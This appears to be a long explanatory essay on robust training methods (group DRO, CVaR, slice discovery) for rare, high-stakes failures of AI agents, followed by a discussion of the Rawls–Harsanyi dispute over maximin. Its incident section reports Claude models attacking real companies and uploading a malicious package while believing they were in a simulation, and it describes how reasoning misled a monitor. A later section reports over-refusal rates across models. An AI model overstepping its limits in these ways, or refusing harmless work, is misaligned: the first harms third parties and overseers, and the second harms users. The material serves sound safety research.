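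The method assumes that a model stopped early will have learned the easy cue and little else, so its errors will come mainly from groups in which the cue is misleading. On Waterbirds, the early-stopped model misclassified 87.5% of the worst group, and these examples made up 19% of its errors. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%. Across four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

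Keeping the list fixed mattered, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 77.1% when the researchers recomputed the list every 10 passes through the data. Swapping each example on the list for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the method works by changing the mixture of groups.

The rarity of high-permission sessions limits how large a share of the agent's training mixture they can become. If Model X is the first model, the list contains 10,148 failures a day, of which 50 are high-permission and the rest are botched calendar entries. High-permission sessions are about 49 times as common among these errors as in ordinary traffic, a greater concentration than on any of the four benchmarks. But with λ = 50, they make up only 0.17% of the enlarged training set, and no value of λ can raise their share above 0.5%.

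### Letting an adversary propose the groups

An adversary can avoid this dilution if it has a simple way to describe the dangerous group. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, designed such a method for settings where the law prevents a developer from recording protected characteristics such as race. Their adversary is a second model that sees each example's input and correct label, but not its group. It gives example i a score f_i between 0 and 1, which determines the example's weight in the main model's loss:

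w_i = 1 + n × f_i / (f₁ + … + f_n)

The two models train in turn, with the main model lowering the weighted loss and the adversary raising it. Dividing the weighted loss by the number of examples, n, gives

average loss + (f₁ × loss₁ + … + f_n × loss_n) / (f₁ + … + f_n)

The second term is the mean loss in the region the adversary picks out. If the agent's logs record permissions, the adversary can score the 100 high-permission sessions near 1 and all others near 0. Each of the 100 then has a weight of about 10,000. The objective is about 0.51 for Model X and about 0.03 for Model Y, where the adversary would pick the unusual sessions instead.

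The adversary has to be simple, because a very flexible one could pick out scattered individual failures, including mislabeled examples, and bring back the problem of the CVaR tail. In experiments on income, law school admission and recidivism data, Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary did best. The method improved predictions for the worst-served group on all three datasets, but it became less effective when the labels were noisy. The method also assumes that the hidden group is related to something in the inputs or labels. If deletions are dangerous only when no backup exists, and the logs contain no trace of backups, the adversary cannot find the dangerous deletions.

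*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes an adversary that searches for inconsistency rather than high loss. Invariant learning trains a model to use only features that predict the answer equally well in every environment, such as every hospital that contributed data. When the environments aren't recorded, the method takes an ordinary trained model, splits the data in two so that the model violates this requirement as much as possible, and then runs invariant learning on the two parts. If the first model classifies birds by their backgrounds, the split should separate images in which the background matches the bird from those in which it doesn't. This depends on the first model having learned the misleading cue and not the reliable one.

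### Clustering what the model represents

GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains an ordinary network, clusters its internal representations of the examples within each class, and then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. Worst-group accuracy was up to 22 points higher than with average-case training.

Clustering can recover a distinction only if the network represents it. On CelebA, GEORGE fell well short of group DRO with true group labels, but clustering features from a different, pretrained network nearly closed the gap. If an agent processes a home directory and a temporary backup in the same way, clustering would put both in one group and miss the confusion the developer needs to find.

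On text, the gains from inferred groups have been small and uneven. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) compared several methods, including their own, which clusters texts by their meaning and the model's predictions, then uses a language model to write new examples for the labels each cluster lacks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Focal loss is a simple baseline that gives difficult examples more weight.

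| Method | Disaster tweets | Business reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 69.5 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 68.7 | 79.4 | 52.0 |
| GEORGE | 70.4 | 78.8 | 56.4 |
| Group DRO | 71.5 | 76.7 | 54.9 |
| AIA² | 71.8 | 80.9 | 57.7 |

Just Train Twice did worse than focal loss on two of the three datasets, and even group DRO did worse on one. The new method beat the best of seven alternatives by 0.3 to 1.5 points without using group labels for training or model selection. Because it both finds clusters and adds examples, the results don't separate the benefit of better groups from that of better data.

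### Every group that a simple rule can describe

A developer who doesn't know which group is dangerous can try to cover every group that a simple rule could pick out. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) does this for models that predict probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if the event happens in about a fraction v of the cases to which it assigns probability v. A predictor that gave every Model X session a 1% chance of failure would be calibrated overall, but its prediction would be 49 percentage points too low for high-permission sessions.

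Multicalibration requires the predictor to be calibrated, within a tolerance ε, on every group in a class C. C might contain every group that a combination of four attributes can define, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out. The groups may overlap, and nobody has to name each one. The learning algorithm repeatedly finds a group in C on which the predictions are miscalibrated and corrects those predictions.

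The amount of data this takes depends far more on how rare the groups are than on how many there are. In the simplest version of the bound, the number of examples grows with log|C| / (ε⁶γ⁶), where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, combinations of four define about 63 million groups, but the logarithm of that number is only about 18. Reducing γ from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the bound by a trillion. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this version, but they still need a minimum group size, as CVaR does, and their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

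One argument for limiting the groups to those defined by simple rules is that an auditor who already knows the outcomes can always assemble a set of people who did better than predicted. Those people may just have been lucky, so it is reasonable to hold a predictor responsible only for groups that someone could have identified from the data beforehand.

Multicalibration would improve warnings about an agent's failures more than it would improve the agent's behavior. If a predictor correctly assigns high-permission sessions a 50% chance of failure, the developer can send those sessions to a person, but the agent is no better at handling them.

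### Why the data cannot settle the question

All these methods add an assumption to the data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method cannot learn which features are invariant from inputs and labels alone. Its example has two binary features and a binary label, which fit the agent's problem well. Suppose the agent uses two cues to decide whether a file is safe to delete: whether a log lists a backup, and whether the folder's name suggests temporary files. The data come equally from two companies, but nobody recorded which company each file came from. The table shows how often each cue gives the right answer in two possible worlds.

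| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, backup log | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| World A, folder name | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| World B, backup log | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World B, folder name | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The backup log is the stable cue in World A, and the folder name is the stable cue in World B. In both worlds, both cues are right for 63.75% of files in the combined data, only the log is right for 11.25%, only the name is right for 21.25%, and neither is right for 3.75%. No algorithm can therefore use these data to determine which world produced them. If the unstable cue were right only 10% of the time at a third company, an agent that had learned to rely on it would usually be wrong there.

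According to the general theorem, any data from a process of this kind could also have come from a different process with different stable features. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with images of colored digits. When the digit's shape was the stable feature, environment inference reached 67.2% accuracy under a changed distribution. When color was the stable feature, accuracy fell to 17.8%, far below chance, because the method still relied on shape. A method given the true environments reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

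The theorem rules out a general-purpose algorithm that can determine from a set of sessions which cue will fail in deployment. It is consistent with the CVaR guarantee, which protects every large enough subpopulation without identifying the one that matters.

Additional information can make the problem solvable. Lin and colleagues propose recording information about each example's origin, such as its date or location, and using it to infer the environments. Their method requires that this information reveal nothing more about the correct answer once the stable features are known. It also requires that, for every unstable feature, some way of dividing the data by this information exposes the instability. In the example, recording the company would be enough.

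In a test on CelebA, the task was to detect smiling, and gender was the misleading cue. The method was not given gender labels. With one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than average-case training. Accuracy rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. An agent's developer could similarly record the customer, the software version and the tools available in each session. This would take little effort, but it would reveal an unstable cue only if the cue's reliability already varied across the recorded sessions.

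### Group labels in the validation data

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice, including the length of the first training run and the number of copies, by measuring worst-group accuracy on a labeled validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results were below those of ordinary training tuned with group labels. CVaR also did much worse when tuned on average accuracy.

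The labels matter because the first model's errors identify the rare group only under the right settings. If the model trains too briefly, it makes errors everywhere, and if it trains too long, it memorizes the rare group, which then doesn't appear on the list of errors. On Waterbirds, only first runs of about 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well. Someone who knows the groups can see which setting works, but average accuracy gives little indication.

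The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled images were enough to keep worst-group accuracy at 86.9%, but with half as many, it fell to 76.0%. However, a random sample of 119 agent sessions would have about a 1% chance of containing a high-permission session. To add some deliberately, a developer would already have to know which group was dangerous. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must know about the misleading cue and define the groups accordingly. The method saves the labor of labeling a large training set, but it doesn't discover a danger that nobody suspected.

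### Slice discovery for language models

Slice discovery, a related line of research, searches a finished model's errors for slices, which are groups of examples that share a pattern a person can understand. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this with less human labeling. The method starts with a few examples whose membership in a slice is known and trains a small classifier on a language model's internal representations to recognize other members. A person then labels the examples whose classification is least certain, and the cycle repeats.

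They tested this on online comments, using representations from Llama 3.1. One classifier, trained on 250 of 12,504 membership labels (2%), was 85.8% accurate at recognizing comments that readers had marked "disagree". A simpler classifier was 83.0% accurate with 1,000 labels (about 8%). Overall, they concluded that 2% to 10% of the labels were needed. Comments marked "sad" or "disagree" were harder to recognize than comments about women or Christians, which were easy to recognize after a few hundred labels, probably because they share vocabulary.

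People had defined all these slices in advance, so the experiment tested whether the method could find the rest of a known slice. That would be useful after an incident, when a developer has one erased archive and wants to find similar sessions. Accuracy would be a poor measure in that case, because if the slice were one session in 10,000, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

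Searching for unknown slices can also turn up false ones, because some apparent patterns are due to chance. If a developer tests 41 unrelated properties at the usual 5% significance level, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to predict errors when none does. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure called JANUS that checks for this. It measures how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the properties among the examples to create decoys, which show how large a difference chance alone can produce. Properties that stand out from the decoys must also show a similar difference on a separate set of examples.

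On two public benchmarks, a search program found groups in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had error rates of 55% to 93%. JANUS tested a list of candidate properties on the same benchmarks, but neither it nor standard statistical tests confirmed any of them. In one earlier analysis, a property's apparent effect shrank from 36 percentage points to 5 when the researchers checked it on new examples.

The benchmarks may have had real patterns despite these results. In simulations with similar sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true 10-point difference less than 4% of the time, and the difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to detect it 80% of the time. JANUS had no advantage over the standard tests, and when no pattern existed, it reported one more often than the best-known standard test did.

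The main obstacle would again be getting enough of Model X's high-permission sessions into the sample, since JANUS excludes properties with too few examples on either side. The size of the difference would be less of an obstacle, because the error rate in those sessions is about 49 points above the rest. Repantis and colleagues also note that JANUS can't detect a kind of failure nobody has proposed.

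Even methods that propose their own slices may rank rare ones last. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies models that first predict understandable concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then a diagnosis. It groups errors by the concepts that the model got wrong. To help people decide which slices to examine first, it scores each slice by how consistent its errors are and multiplies that score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the slice's effective size and τ is a constant. A slice with N equal to a tenth of τ keeps less than 10% of its score. This is a sensible way to filter out noise, but a slice of five erased archives could end up at the bottom of the list. A developer concerned about rare catastrophes would have to include severity in the ranking.

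### Groups defined by the model's beliefs

So far, a group has been a fixed set of inputs. But a language model's behavior may depend on what it concludes about its situation, such as whether a target is real or whether the user has authorized an attack. Membership in a group like "sessions the model takes for a simulation" depends on the model's parameters, so training can move a session into or out of the group. To label these sessions, the developer has to infer the model's beliefs from its written reasoning, answers to questions or internal activity, because the inputs alone aren't enough.

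The best-known belief of this kind is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it expects someone to check, tests may never reveal the dangerous group. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation can also be dangerous, because it may act as if nothing it does can cause harm. Simulated training can't reproduce this mistake exactly, because a model in a simulation would be correct to believe it is in one.

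### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Four incidents at Anthropic involved this condition. In each, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, it was in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the first three:

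- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

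In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed. It then broke into an unrelated party's systems.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information about their surroundings. It revised that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had behaved in misaligned ways because they reasoned with bias about whether their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

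The evidence on Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to assign a session to a group defined by belief. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. But when researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged signs of reality in only about 1% of its steps. Researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful path about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

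A different belief mattered for Opus 4.7, which had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Adding a record that confirmed the company's existence barely changed how often the model acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. A developer who had grouped sessions by whether the model thought the target was real would have put these sessions in the wrong group.

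Written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. A simple rule could describe that combination, so it is the kind of group that multicalibration covers. But the rule would have needed an accurate record of whether the session had internet access, and everyone involved believed it had none. Group DRO with named groups would also have put these sessions among the harmless ones. Such runs were also rare, at six of the 141,006 in the July review, or about one in 23,500, so even a CVaR guarantee at one in 10,000 would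 not have covered them.

A milder warning had appeared during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, some of which had no working solution. A search for slices might have found this pattern, but someone would still have had to recognize that the behavior could carry over to real systems.

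Developers may be able to improve a model's behavior in a dangerous group without identifying that group precisely. Anthropic created training tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model only for stopping, but it didn't use them in the final version of Mythos 5. In a later experiment, it trained an earlier version of the model further on a broader set of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The test was a simulation, so it can't show how the model would behave in the real condition.

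### Evidence that a method finds dangers in advance

Explaining an incident afterward is much easier than predicting it. To test whether a discovery method can predict dangers, researchers could freeze the method and its data on a given date and have it produce a ranked list of 20 conditions. An outside evaluator would keep the list and, a year later, count how many serious incidents occurred under a listed condition. The conditions would have to be specific, since "sessions with internet access" would cover a large share of incidents without helping anyone decide what to fix. A group of experienced engineers should write a list of the same length from the same information, to check whether the method adds anything to their judgment.

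Serious incidents are too few to measure a method's success rate precisely. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Planted failures could provide more cases. One team would train models to fail under secret conditions, some as rare as one session in 100,000 and some dependent on what the model believes. Another team would search for these failures without using group labels, even to choose its method's settings. Some models would have no planted failure, so the researchers could count false alarms.

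If the method found all of 29 planted conditions, the researchers could be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of conditions like them. Natural failures may be harder to find, because the training that plants a failure can leave its own traces. A low score would therefore be a strong reason not to rely on the method, and a high score would justify a trial on real deployments. The planted conditions should also include some that are missing from the session logs or recorded wrongly, as with the internet access in Anthropic's exercises.

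## What pessimism costs

A developer who doesn't know which group is dangerous can guard against more of them, but the extra caution usually makes the model worse at ordinary work. Even in the three-group example, Model Y fails in 1,980 more routine sessions a day than Model X. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on when it is reasonable to judge a choice by its worst case. John Rawls and John Harsanyi disagreed about this in the 1970s.

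### Rawls and Harsanyi on the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls (1999) uses it in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, to support a theory of a just society. He imagines people choosing their society's principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, wealth or position. If they follow maximin, they judge every arrangement by how its worst-off members fare.

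Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions whose results depend on circumstances the chooser can't control. The table gives the gains in dollars, with an added column for the average if all the circumstances are equally likely.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −700 | 800 | 1,200 | 433 |
| B | −800 | 700 | 1,400 | 433 |
| C | 500 | 600 | 800 | 633 |

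Maximin selects C, because the worst it can bring is a gain of $500. But Rawls says that maximin is not a suitable rule for uncertain choices in general. He names three features of a situation that make it plausible:

- The chooser has no reliable estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

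The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* reports that Rawls later thought unreliable probabilities mattered less than the other two conditions for using maximin. It also stresses that people behind the veil choose once and can't renegotiate.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin lets a remote possibility determine every choice. Suppose you live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you would stay in New York, however unlikely the crash and however much better the job. Harsanyi would instead weigh the chance of a crash against the benefit of the better job. If the better job is worth 1 unit to you and death would be a loss of 100,000 units, flying is the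 better choice whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 100,000.

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximizing the expected result would give nearly the same advice. Rawls's table fits this claim, since C also has the highest average when the circumstances are equally likely. If circumstance 3 had a 90% chance and the others 5% each, B would have an expected gain of $1,255 and C only $775, yet maximin would still select C.

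Rawls raised a similar difficulty himself. In his example, one option pays either 0 or n dollars, and the other pays either 1/n dollars or 1 dollar. Maximin always selects the second, even when n is a million and the guaranteed amount is a millionth of a dollar. Rawls replied that such extreme trade-offs can't arise in designing a society, because its other principles and the way its institutions work rule them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the guaranteed 1/n would be the right choice for someone who needed exactly that amount to stay alive.

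Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is mainly about moral ideals. Rawls's veil of ignorance represents autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's version, which gives everyone an equal chance of being anyone, represents an impersonal concern for total welfare. Those ideals have little bearing on an agent's sessions, so only the narrower question of when maximin is a sensible way to handle risk carries over to alignment.

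### Rawls's conditions in deployment

Rare, high-stakes deployment partly meets the condition about probabilities. A developer can count high-permission sessions in current traffic but can't reliably predict how many there will be once users trust the agent more. If a kind of session has never occurred, the developer has no data for estimating how often it will.

Whether the alternatives are intolerable depends on the harm. Losing the only copy of a finished television season might be intolerable, but deleting a file that has a backup would not be. Unlike the people behind Rawls's veil, developers can also replace a bad model within weeks. The case for maximin is therefore strongest for harm that replacing the model can't undo.

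The condition about small gains is the easiest to overlook. The developer gives up little by choosing Y over X, since the routine failure rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. An agent that refused every task would never erase an archive, but it would be useless, so the gains above that minimum would clearly be important.

Group DRO is less extreme than maximin because it averages within each group. Maximin couldn't distinguish X from Y, since either might erase an archive. But Harsanyi's objection still applies, because group DRO ignores how common each group is. A group that came up once in a billion sessions would count as much as routine work. The developer also can't use Rawls's reply that extreme trade-offs never arise. In the earlier example with groups H and N, worst-case value selected policy P, which gained 0.02 in one group and lost 0.48 in the other.

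### Weighing harm by its probability

Harsanyi's approach would keep the average and put the severity into the loss. Suppose a failure in a high-permission session does 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure. The expected harm per session is then

X: 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.0099 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 0.50 × 1,000 ≈ 0.060

Y: 0.99 × 0.012 + 0.0099 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 0.013

The average now favors Y by a wide margin, without any worst-case rule. But the developer has to estimate how bad the failure is and how often the situation occurs, which group DRO did not require to choose Y. These estimates can be rough. At a severity of 1,000, Y remains the better choice unless high-permission sessions are rarer than about one in 250,000, so the developer could overestimate their frequency 25-fold and still choose correctly.

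If high-permission sessions were only one in a billion, Y would add about 4,000 times as much harm in routine sessions as it prevented in high-permission ones, and group DRO would still select it. Weighting group DRO's loss by severity makes this worse. Model Y fails in 1% of high-permission sessions, which gives that group a loss of 10, while the routine loss cannot exceed 1. Group DRO would therefore select an agent that failed in every routine session if this reduced high-permission failures from 1% to 0.99%. Minimizing expected harm would limit this trade, because halving Y's high-permission failures would prevent one every two days, which is worth at most 500 additional routine failures a day.

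Expected harm is the better guide when a developer has even rough figures for severity and frequency. The worst-case rule has an advantage when either figure is missing, for example because the agent has just received a new tool.

### Unlikely prompts and hopeless groups

A large uncertainty set can contain deployments that will never happen. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that when DRO covers prompts, responses and preference labels together, the adversary can put weight on highly unlikely prompts. Training then focuses on these at the expense of the prompts people actually send.

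Their own method lets the adversary change only the labels, which they consider the least reliable part of the data. If a fraction q of annotators prefer a response and the model prefers it too, the adversary lowers q to

q − √( ρ × q × (1 − q) )

where ρ sets the degree of pessimism. With q = 0.7, the result is 0.66 for ρ = 0.008 and 0.56 for ρ = 0.1, so a more pessimistic setting makes the model less confident about disputed preferences. When all annotators agree, nothing changes.

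To measure the downside of pessimism, they reversed some of the preferences in the training data. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response.

| Training | Correct labels | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| An earlier DRO method | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
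| New method, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| New method, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| New method, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The most pessimistic setting scored 2.6 points lower than ordinary DPO when the labels were correct and 2.3 points higher when most of them were wrong. On correct labels, the mildest setting appeared to do no worse than ordinary DPO, but a language model acting as judge ranked ordinary DPO above all three settings.

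A test on a public health task gave a starker result. With correct labels, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and the robust method won 35.3%. With 30% of the labels reversed, ordinary DPO won 45.0% and the robust method won 63.9%. Oddly, the robust method did better with worse labels, which suggests that the individual figures are imprecise. Still, both experiments indicate that the right amount of pessimism depends on how unreliable the data are. Standard DRO also did poorly in the RLHF experiments by Wang and colleagues.

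Some groups hardly improve with more training. Harsanyi describes a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because that patient is worse off. Group DRO similarly keeps adding weight to a group with high loss even when that loss can hardly fall. Using regret instead of loss is meant to avoid this problem.

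Holland and Hamada (2024) note in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* that emphasizing rare, difficult examples usually means suppressing or ignoring most of the training data.

### Mislabeled examples

Wrong labels cause a related problem, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabeled example receives a high loss. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on 5,049 training records from a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than average-case training, even for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then removed the 1,000 records that ordinary models fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, and both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels harmed average-case training only slightly but the DRO methods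 badly.

Their remedy is to ignore the highest losses. In each batch of training data, the algorithm sorts the examples by loss, sets aside the top fraction ε as probable errors, and applies DRO to the rest. An example set aside in one step can return in a later one if its loss falls. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of CVaR with and without this trimming.

| Dataset | Measure | Average-case training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
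|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | Average | 95.0 | 82.8 | 92.9 |
| CelebA faces | Worst group | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| Online comments | Average | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| Online comments | Worst group | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Reoffending | Average | 69.3 | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| Reoffending | Worst group | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |

On CelebA, ordinary CVaR lowered average accuracy by 12 points, and trimming recovered 10 of them while also helping the worst group. Much of the loss that seemed to come from pessimism therefore came from training on bad examples. This doesn't hold for every version of DRO, since trimming did not restore average accuracy when the researchers used a chi-squared set. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues on the same images, group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, but it used group labels.

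Trimming is dangerous when the important group is very rare. The best ε on CelebA was about 0.5%, while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the images, so trimming could not remove the whole group. For the agent, the same ε would trim 5,000 of a day's sessions. If erased archives have the highest losses, the algorithm would trim all 50 of Model X's high-permission failures and learn nothing from them.

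The theory has the same limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of two quantities, three times the trimmed CVaR and

(3σ / α) × √( ε / (1 − ε) )

where σ² is an upper bound on the mean squared loss. With α at one in 10,000, ε at 0.5% and σ as low as 0.1, the second quantity is about 213, which says nothing about a loss that can't exceed 1. Having people check the highest-loss examples would be safer than discarding them automatically, although checking 5,000 sessions a day would be expensive.

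### Making the better-served groups worse

A worst-group score doesn't measure what happens to any other group. Suppose Model Z fails in 2% of sessions of every kind. Its score is 0.02, the same as Y's, although it has 7,920 more routine failures a day and one more erased archive. Philosophers use the term "leveling down" for cases where equality increases only because the better-off lose something.

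Maximin permits leveling down but does not favor it. Rawls answered this with a tie-breaking rule, which Harsanyi describes in a footnote. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off person, the rule compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. It selects model Y over Z, because Y's second-worst group fails in 1.2% of sessions and Z's in 2%. But exact ties are rare in training. If Z failed in 1.99% of sessions in every group, there would be no tie, and maximin would select Z.

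Some objectives raise low losses. Holland and Hamada first transform the losses to emphasize the high ones, then penalize any distance from a fixed threshold, in either direction. An example with a loss below the threshold therefore pushes the parameters toward a higher loss. In image classification, this can discourage a network from becoming overconfident without necessarily changing its answers. On a small network, the method achieved better accuracy across levels of image corruption than the alternatives they tested. If the loss measures real harm, however, there is no reason to raise it, and penalizing only losses above the threshold would be safer.

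### Refusing harmless requests

The clearest measured drawback of pessimism in language models is over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The safety training that causes this rarely uses group DRO, but it has a similar aim, since it gives harmful requests far more influence than their share of traffic would give them.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, most now several generations old. The table gives the results for five of them on OR-Bench, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky.

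| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests given unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |

Llama-3-8B refused to help build a website for debate about freedom of speech. But models that over-refused more were little safer overall. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers was −0.03, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. An earlier study of 32 models using OR-Bench found a correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal, according to *Blind Refusal* (2026). Different measures of safety may explain part of the gap. A score based on refusing harmful requests rises when a model refuses more of everything, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless answer to a harmful request as safe.

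Refusal rates vary even more among newer models in a specialized field. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task but differed in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and colleagues also scored how well each model distinguished between risk levels, by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of high-risk ones it refused. A model that refused everything would score zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching high-risk requests, so its additional refusals had a drawback without a matching benefit on this test. Nearly all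 the strict refusals from Anthropic's models contained the same policy reason, which they interpret as a sign of safeguards in the service around the models. A different training objective would not remove refusals caused by such safeguards.

When training causes false refusals, the content of the data seems to matter more than the degree of caution. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as a plea for help, and a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this by removing the harmful parts from training requests. Safety-trained models still refused what was left, but less often as rewording made it less like the original. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training only on the reasons for refusing, without the refusals themselves, reduced false refusals and rarely compromised safety.

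Comparisons of training methods support the same conclusion. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), one existing method often rejected more than 10% of harmless queries, while the new method rejected close to none and was safer. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal has been harder to avoid in models that reason before answering. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that one earlier method protected poorly against harmful requests and another refused many harmless ones. Its own method still over-refused in some settings.

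The effect on other skills can be small. *AdvChain* (2025) trained two reasoning models on examples in which the model corrects a bad line of thought. Changes in their scores on three mathematics and programming tests ranged from a 0.6-point gain to a 2.0-point drop.

A worst-group objective will penalize over-refusal only if harmless requests that sound risky are one of its groups. If the two error rates in the table were the group losses, group DRO would select Qwen-2.5-7B, whose higher rate is only 0.8%. For Llama-3-8B, it would reduce refusals, because the over-refusal rate of 11.1% is far above the unsafe-answer rate of 0.3%. Reducing refusals is sensible if the two errors are equally harmful, but it is reckless if one unsafe answer could help someone build a weapon.

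### What each remedy gives up

Słowik and Bottou subtract a calibration constant from each group's loss, which stops a group whose loss can't be reduced from taking up all the training. But someone has to choose these constants, and if the one for high-permission sessions is too high, training will neglect those sessions even though the objective looks satisfied.

Another remedy is to blend the average with the worst case:

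(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × worst-group loss

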